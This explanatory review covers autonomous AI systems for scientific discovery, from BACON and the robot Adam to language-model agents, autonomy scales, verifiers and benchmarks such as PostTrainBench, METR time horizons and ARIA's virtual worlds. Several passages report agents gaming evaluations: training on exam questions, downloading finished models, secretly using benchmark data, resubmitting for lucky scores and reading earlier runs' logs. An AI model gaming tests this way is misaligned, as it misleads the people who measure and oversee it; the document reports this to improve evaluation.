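# Autonomous AI systems for scientific discovery: how they are tested and whether they should run unattended

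## What it means for an AI system to do science without human direction

An autonomous discovery system is an AI system that forms hypotheses or conjectures and tests or proves them without step-by-step human direction. Researchers have worked towards such systems since the 1960s, first with programs that looked for patterns in data and later with robots that ran their own biology experiments. Since about 2023, most new systems have used large language models, which generate text and computer code and can operate other software. These systems now work on problems in mathematics, machine learning, chemistry and biology. How much they do without people depends on what counts as direction, which the people who build and study them define differently.

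Science is commonly simplified to a loop in which someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs a test, interprets the result, and revises the hypothesis or the question. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that integrate substantial parts of this loop. By that standard, a program that predicts protein structures is a tool, though one very useful to science, because people give it the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

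A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out research, it has to be part of an agent, which is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the output goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and sometimes other agents to work with. A swarm is a large group of agents working in parallel on a shared problem.

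Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, give an example from their work in Berlin. The researcher supplies a question with evaluation criteria, the software and data, and notes on what has already failed. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan, then starts running experiments once the researcher approves. Its instructions are to change one variable at a time, run a quick sanity check before a full benchmark, and write every result into a running report. Eight hours into one session, the agent was managing six training runs in parallel and had scheduled three checks on them. The longest session lasted more than 20 hours with no human intervention.

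### From BACON to language-model agents

Early programs automated single parts of the scientific process. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *BACON* (Langley, 1977) used a few rules of thumb to discover empirical laws in numerical data. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio; if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product; if something stayed constant, it proposed that as a law.

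In an idealised example, three planets have distances from the sun, D, of 1, 4 and 9, and orbital periods, P, of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P and gets 1, 0.5 and 0.33. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is 1 for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also recovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

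People had already picked the two columns of numbers, however, which probably made Kepler's law much easier to find. In an experiment described in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received equivalent figures without being told what they measured. Four of them found the law and a fifth came close.

Adam, a robot that a team based at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005, went round the whole loop with physical experiments. Its question concerned baker's yeast: which genes encode certain enzymes that yeast is known to have, but whose genes nobody had identified? Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, set out the steps:

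- Adam found genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis of the form "this yeast gene encodes that enzyme".
- From a logical model of yeast metabolism, it deduced which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain lacking the gene.
- The robot grew that strain and a normal one, each with and without the nutrient.
- Software analysed the growth curves statistically to confirm or refute the hypothesis, and the result could then update the model.

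Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs and used earlier results to choose what to test next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which robots carry out experiments chosen by an algorithm. These laboratories often search for the best material or reaction conditions without testing any explicit explanation.

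Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, proposed that the field aim to build, by 2050, AI systems that do research autonomously and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King, writing in August 2026, thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

Language models widened the range of work that one system could attempt. Adam could only generate hypotheses that its logical model of yeast could express, whereas a language model can propose one in any field that people write about and can write the code to test it. In 2023 Coscientist combined a language model with web search, code execution and automated equipment to design and perform chemistry tasks. ChemCrow gave a language model specialist chemical tools. In 2024 The AI Scientist carried out machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. King judges that most such systems still depend on people to define their objectives and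 curate their data, and on existing tools.

### Four human roles

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano calls Adam and Eve "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people designed the problem and the process in detail. They agree about what the robots did but use "autonomous" differently. The word covers four separate jobs that a person can keep or give up: picking the question, defining what counts as success, watching the run, and checking the result.

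People chose Adam's question and wrote the statistical criteria for confirming a hypothesis. Adam was designed to run the experiments unsupervised, with people only supplying yeast strains and consumables. Afterwards people checked its conclusions, confirming three with manual experiments and finding support for six more in the literature. In much recent work in mathematics, people likewise set the problem and check the results, while the system works alone in between. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a research team asked the agent Aletheia to calculate quantities called eigenweights, which it did without intervention. When Aletheia worked through a set of 700 open problems, human experts judged whether its candidate solutions were correct and new.

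Choosing the question is probably the part of science that people have handed over to AI least. One difficulty is that nobody can yet say precisely what makes a question worth asking. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a workable stand-in for curiosity, which rewards an agent for actions whose consequences it predicts badly. Agents trained this way learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores. Scientific interest has been harder to define. Krenn's group had more than 100 research group leaders rate over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, but still cannot explain what makes one interesting. Guo, Di and colleagues, in the review *Autonomous scientific discovery* (December 2026), expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability.

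In an unattended run, no person watches or approves the system's steps between the start and the final output. A long-horizon goal is one that a system pursues over days, weeks or longer, choosing the intermediate steps itself. Either can occur without the other. A one-hour coding job that nobody watches is unattended but has a short horizon. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the opposite case, a workspace where agents pursue open-ended mathematical research along several lines at once while the user keeps redirecting them. The Berlin agent falls in between. It can work alone for 20 hours, but over the course of a project the researcher periodically reads the report and changes the priorities.

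Running a system unattended and giving it a longer goal create different problems. If nobody is watching, a mistake in the second hour can affect all the work up to the twentieth, and Zimmer and colleagues warn that their agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long. A longer goal leaves more of the intermediate decisions to the system, even if somebody is reading the logs.

Both terms differ from a system's time horizon, a common measure of capability. The time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. An agent may need only an hour for a task that would take a person a day.

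### Scales of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, from which the familiar levels of driving automation descend. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a small open language model whose developers used agents throughout the project, gives a clear example of such a scale for research.

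| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic assistance | People direct and carry out the work; AI helps with individual steps |
| L2 | Partial automation | AI carries out procedures that people have specified; people deal with exceptions |
| L3 | Conditional autonomy | AI runs and adapts routine work; people approve the decisions that matter |
| L4 | High autonomy | AI plans, executes and iterates alone, within objectives and limits that people set |
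| L5 | Full autonomy | AI also chooses the research objectives and coordinates work across stages, with no routine direction |

The step from L3 to L4 removes the person who approves decisions during the run, and the step to L5 removes the person who picks the question, but no level specifies who checks the result.

Nine of the model's main developers rated 11 kinds of task on this scale. Only one of their 99 ratings was an L5. The team placed deployment and the running and monitoring of experiments at L4, the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at L2, and everything else at L3. These are the developers' own impressions of one project, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to distrust a single autonomy rating for a whole system.

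*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead bases its scale on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. An agent can therefore reach the top of this scale while working on a question that a person assigned, which would make it an L4 in the table. Scales also differ in how hard the top is to reach. This one lists The AI Scientist as an example of the observer level, whereas *AutoResearch AI* (2026) treats AI-led research as a future target, separate from bounded assistance, AI execution that people verify, and automated pipelines.

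Even on one scale, raters can disagree. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, had a second person re-rate ten systems, and the two raters agreed on the autonomy level only half the time. (The second rater saw only abstracts, which probably made this worse.)

A higher level of autonomy also doesn't make a system better. King, who uses his own six-level scale, reports autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk, and notes that a fully autonomous system might produce trivial or incorrect work. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an "unacceptable operational risk" at large shared research facilities, where a failed experiment is very expensive, and recommends that they stop at lower levels.

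### Verifiers, and how an error comes to light

If no one watches the run, it matters a great deal whether something else catches mistakes. A verifier is a program or procedure that decides whether an output is correct or how good it is. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, argues that the main constraint on autonomous science is now the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust, and no longer raw capability.

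Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how strongly a pass guarantees that a result is correct and how hard it is for a wrong result to pass. Proof assistants come first, followed by tests that a computer can execute, physical experiments and simulators, checks against cited sources, scores from trained models, the judgment of human experts, agreement among agents and, last, a model's opinion of its own output. Human experts rank low because the ranking concerns how easily the system under test can influence the check, and a well-written wrong argument can mislead an expert.

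Mathematics has the best verifier, the proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean. Each check takes little computation, so an agent can make many attempts and keep only those that pass. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Proofs in ordinary prose depend on human readers until someone translates them into a formal language.

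In computing, an agent can run a program and measure the result, often within minutes. A pass means less than it does in Lean, because a test covers only the cases it contains. A pass can also mislead because of contamination or reward hacking, two problems that recur throughout the study of these systems. Contamination means that a test's answers are in the model's training data or that the model can find them online. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Either can produce a high score without a discovery. Some research outputs can't be scored by computation, so people have to grade them. In a shadow evaluation, for instance, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result.

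Laboratory science is slower. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical one took four days to finish. Kitano contrasts science with board games, where AI systems improved by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves. In science, the space of hypotheses has no clear boundary, the recorded data are often inaccurate, and testing an idea takes far more resources than trying a move. One advantage of laboratory work is that a physical measurement does not depend on how confident or persuasive the system is.

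An AI system can test its hypotheses with physical experiments and still reach a wrong conclusion. Adam predicted that a yeast gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, tested the prediction with 11 nutrients, and confirmed it. Sparkes and colleagues count this as a wrong conclusion. The gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could also explain the growth pattern, though they allow that the gene may do both jobs. The measurements were sound, but Adam's model of yeast did not represent that kind of regulation. Adam therefore could not formulate the rival explanation, and more rounds of the same loop would not have exposed the problem. Language-model agents can formulate many more rival explanations, but they can also attach an unsupported explanation to a real measurement. Ding and colleagues note that the experiment will not catch this, because it shows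 only whether an effect occurred.

Few of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, most of them for research on AI itself, used a strong check inside the loop. Nine were described as feeding their results back into the next step. In seven of those, the signal driving the loop was internal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's verdict. In an eighth, the released material did not demonstrate the feedback loop the developers claimed. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose each next experiment. Twenty of the 24 systems had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

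## Research tasks scored by a program

The easiest way to find out what an agent can do alone is to give it a task that a program can score. No expert has to read the output, so researchers can run the same test hundreds of times and repeat it whenever a new model comes out. Such a test, called a benchmark, has a written task, a limit on time or computing power, a scoring program whose answers the agent should not be able to see, and usually a human result for comparison.

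Benchmarks differ in how much of the research process they cover. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues list about a dozen in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In CORE-Bench (2024), the agent receives the code and data behind a published study and has to reproduce its results. Contamination is a risk because the correct results are already published. RE-Bench (2025) compares agents with human experts working under time limits on seven machine-learning engineering problems. In both benchmarks, people have already decided what to study and how to recognise success.

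### Training a small language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom to choose their method. It tests whether they can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a base language model, which merely continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Each agent had a small base model, one graphics processor, internet access and 10 hours to raise the model's score on a specified exam, such as competition mathematics or medical dialogue. Agents received no starter code or training data. The benchmark paired each of four base models with each of seven exams, for 28 combinations. Another language model checked every run for cheating, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

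In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python functions. It looked for a public dataset of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove exercises that matched the exam, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the training hit a time limit 38% of the way through. The agent had wasted more than half its time on one bad estimate. Without help, it cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing configuration file, and began a final round with 48 minutes left. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the agent's model calls cost $4.62.

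The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. Untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the official versions, post-trained by the models' own developers, averaged 51.1%. Some of the agents' gain probably came only from getting the format right, because base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

The official versions are also an odd standard of comparison, because their developers used thousands of hours of processor time and wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas each agent had 10 hours and worked on only one exam. This helps explain why an agent beat Google's own version of one model at calling software functions, by 89% to 67%, while agents remained far behind on most other exams.

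Scores have risen since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for that model's official version. The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions, while the best agent in March closed about 36%, averaged over all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the official version at function calling (93.5% against 84%) but much worse at creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

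PostTrainBench is therefore not yet solved, but developers are starting to prepare for it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several scaffolds that raised scores on it and a way to generate similar tasks for training agents. Scores from agents trained on such tasks will be weaker evidence of general research ability.

### Research calculations in physics

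For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 research problems with unpublished answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Some contributors used results from their own notes, but more often contributors changed a condition in a calculation they had already published, so that the old answer no longer applied.

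One problem builds on a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding number in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them with a program that handles points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem. The team estimates that the few other people with the right background would have needed several days before modern agents existed. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

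Physicists often write the same answer in equivalent ways, which makes it hard for a program to grade. The team therefore added numerical values to the problems so that each answer was numerical and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 with web access. Because most agents did about as well offline, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

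The best agents solve nearly every problem in this test, so there is little left to measure. Each agent had only one attempt, and a score of 49 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to just under 100%. The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the contributors then found mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem that no agent solved asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its intended answer depends on wordplay.

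Grading only the final number also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, requires a full derivation with the right conventions and conditions. Forty-three of its problems change an assumption in a published paper, and the model has to work out which of the paper's results still hold.

### Time horizons

A score of 36.5% on one benchmark can't be compared directly with 98% on another. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long people take to complete them. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and broadly the same tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts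 each task six times, and reviewers look for reward hacking in the runs that automatic checks flag.

The next step, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, is to fit a logistic regression to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

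In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27 hours is less certain than the doubling time. Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so there have been few of them. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours measured on this set was unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that for long tasks, the human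 time is more often a guess than a measurement. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found the same pattern. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

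In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

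METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes professionals who are new to it. Somebody who already knew the project would often be faster, so a 27-hour task on METR's scale may take an insider much less than 27 hours.

### What a 27-hour horizon implies

A 50% chance of success is not enough for most unattended work. A simple model gives a rough idea of what a horizon means at other levels of reliability. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours, when its horizon is *h* hours, is then

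2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* = 27, the chance of a fatal error is about 2.5% per hour. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. On a task of 167 hours, roughly a working month, it would succeed 1.4% of the time.

This is a simplification. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of time, which has a different shape. It gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steeply that chance falls. METR estimates *k* separately for each model. The right-hand column below uses *k* = 1 only for illustration.

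| Task length in human time | Constant chance of failure per hour | Logistic curve, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 8.7 hours | 80% | 76% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 36% | 40% |
| 167 hours | 1.4% | 14% |

The two curves have the same horizon and agree closely for tasks that take up to about a week, but they differ tenfold for tasks that take a month. We can therefore infer very little from a time horizon alone about tasks much longer than that horizon.

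Real agents depart from the constant-failure model in at least two ways. They can notice and repair some of their errors, as Opus 4.5 did when its training timed out, so a mistake does not always make them fail the task. Their success also depends heavily on the task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results, and running the agent again would be a good remedy. But rerunning does not help with tasks that the agent always fails.

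### Longer runs towards a fixed metric

Agents can usefully run for days if a program scores their work along the way. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model, and an automatic test measures each version against a fixed target, such as how well the model predicts text. The automated weak-to-strong researcher, by Wen and colleagues (2026), uses parallel agents to study the harder problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for people trying to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents are scored on the strong model's performance after training. Kirgis and colleagues note that they outdid humans in a limited comparison.

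*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a run. It covers ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, searched the web, and wrote a short paper proposing a training method. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. The result went to a shared forum, where the other agents could copy the code and improve on it.

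The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing one symptom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each of these the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

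For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. But when the researchers gave the agents only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise, so the agents' success depended partly on how well people had designed the measure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was far from even. The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

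Another of their experiments, more informative about autonomy, compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The agents apparently did not need help choosing a method once somebody had set the goal and the measure. They still needed monitoring, because the team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and others had secretly used benchmark data.

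None of this is a 48-hour task by METR's definition, which counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Chen's agents did build on earlier results, but each experiment took about half an hour of training and ended with a score. If a method failed, the agents could go back to the best one so far. Errors accumulate much more slowly in this kind of search than in a long argument whose last step depends on all the others.

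### From short tests to open-ended discovery

If the measured trend continued, agents' horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month, the length of a research project, in about 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at the current rate. Under the constant-failure model, a 99% chance of success on month-long tasks requires a horizon of about 11,500 hours, which is 8.7 doublings, or a little over two and a half years, away. Whether an agent with that horizon could make discoveries by itself depends on how closely the tests resemble discovery.

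Contamination is probably the smaller worry for the best of these tests. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and the answers to TheoPhysEval were unpublished when the agents took it, though Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. PostTrainBench is more exposed because its agents have internet access and its exams are public. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the exam questions and others downloading a finished model instead of training their own.

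A more serious problem is that a program can score only certain kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when graded on the work as a whole instead of on what an algorithm can check. The choice of tasks may affect how fast agents appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever scores well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks and training therefore favour the same kind of problem, and progress on benchmarks may overstate progress elsewhere.

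Figures from real workplaces suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents did on the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

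The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts that extend METR's curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths he infers from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times Google's. These ratios should be treated with some caution because he converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. Some of the gap may also come from METR's use of people new to the task, but that could hardly account for a factor of 33. The messiness of real work probably explains a good part of the rest.

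The tests also leave out a step that comes before a task begins. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't choose hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by trying to raise a score. They developed shadow evaluations to test these abilities. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes only late in the process. Somebody first has to build a theory, ask a good question of it, and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier, related problem when the original proves too hard, and they suggest new problems that dwell on details people find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues say they have not quantified this.

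Such observations can go out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured in one model is evidence only about that model on that date, while measured capabilities tend to persist in later models. The newest evidence still shows that models are weak at choosing what to measure. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful.

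## Tests in which the system chooses the experiments

When an agent analyses a finished dataset, someone else has already chosen what to vary and what to measure. The analysis can still be difficult. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested whether systems could work out what drives an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, from tables of up to 10 million rows. The best system scored 0.49 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its hypotheses were right with how many of the planted effects it found. But no analysis can decide between two explanations that fit the data equally well. That requires a new measurement for which the explanations predict different results.

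*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated world. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. This could mean that colliding balls exchange colours or that each ball flips to the other colour. Red-blue collisions can't distinguish between these explanations, so GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Both would have turned blue if each ball flipped colour, but they stayed red, as expected if balls exchange colours.

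An agent with a limited budget must also decide which uncertainties to resolve and when it has enough evidence to stop. Researchers mostly test these skills with simulations or recorded laboratory data, because real experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

### Worlds with hidden laws

DiscoveryWorld (2024), an early test in which language-model agents choose the experiments, is a text-based simulator with 120 tasks. Its 24 environments cover eight domains at three levels of difficulty, according to *PhysGym* (2025). The agent has to run experiments inside the simulation to get from first exploration to a finished discovery. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that DiscoveryWorld scores completing the task separately from explaining the result, which helps to expose lucky successes.

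In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used three newer benchmarks: NewtonBench, ActiveSciBench-Chem and DiscoverPhysics. Each hides a mechanism that the agent has to recover by experiment. NewtonBench has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its designers altered known laws so that a model can't just recite them (Murphy, 2026, *Model Discovery Agent*). In one kind of task, the agent chooses two masses and the distance between them, is told the resulting force, and has to find the formula within a limited number of queries.

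Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, point out that a NewtonBench agent knows from the start which variables matter. In their own ActiveSciBench-Chem, the agent must find the law for the speed of an enzyme reaction, which may depend on temperature, acidity and the concentrations of five substances.

DiscoverPhysics has 22 simulated worlds, with hidden features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that reverse direction over time. In each round, the agent places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns noisy measurements of their motion. Finally, the agent submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the agent needs a program whose error on unseen particles is below 10% of the natural spread in their motion, and an explanation that a language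 model scores at least 0.9 out of 1 using a human-written rubric.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five. It predicted the motion more accurately than Claude but explained it slightly less well. Both models did worst on worlds with hidden structure, such as a third species of particle.

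Wiemann and colleagues also separated choosing experiments from analysing them by rerunning the test with randomly placed particles. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws, so any drop in its score measures how much its own choices had helped. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments. Open-weight models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their experiments were no more informative than random ones.

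Yang and colleagues did not tell their agents that there was a law to find, unlike in the tests above. Their framework, LongChang, places an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes, with only the instruction to explore freely for up to 100 turns. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differs from ordinary physics. A discovery counts only if the agent states the law correctly and its recorded experiments support every claim in its report.

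GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Some models may have scored zero because a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a report. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its success rate rose only to 28.6%, so noticing that something is odd is just part of the difficulty. Allowing 500 turns did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40.

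The scene with ordinary physics was a test for false alarms. The judge, another language model, rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it, either because they claimed a law that did not exist or because they gave too little support for their explanation of ordinary behaviour.

### ARIA's AI scientist benchmark

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, wanted to settle an argument about whether language models can find rules unlike any in their training data. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules that do not hold on Earth and three to six instruments for investigating them.

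The agents worked in a scaffold called Albert, which splits the research into roles. An explorer makes the initial observations. A theorist proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds also had some rules that no model found. ARIA reports a large improvement over models from six months earlier.

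These results show each model's best performance, because ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the highest score. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) add in the full report, *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, that wrong rules do not lower the score, so a model that found three rules and invented two more would score the same as one that found only the three. This is a serious omission for anyone considering unattended runs. In early runs, some agents also looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, until ARIA isolated the runs from each other.

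In ARIA's other test, the agent mixes 40 base compounds to make the best possible material, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. Letting agents write their own analysis code, or carry general lessons from one run to the next, made surprisingly little difference to the scores. When agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's programs were also too large for the computing power available.

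### Autonomous Science Bench

Instead of invented worlds, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, use measurements from published laboratory studies. Their benchmark has six campaigns, each a series of experiments towards one goal. The hardest involves alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. The goal is high coercivity, which means that a magnetised material is hard to demagnetise. It runs as follows:

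- The agent receives its instructions and some seed data, in this case measurements of 10 alloys spread evenly over the possible compositions.
- It orders a batch of 16 alloys from a pool of 604, and a program standing in for the laboratory returns the recorded measurements. The agent does this four times and can never order the same alloy twice, so it sees at most 64 of the 604.
- The laboratory program writes every order and result into a ledger that the agent can't change.
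- After the last round, the agent delivers a small program that predicts a score for any alloy. A separate verifier runs it on 307 alloys that the agent could never order.

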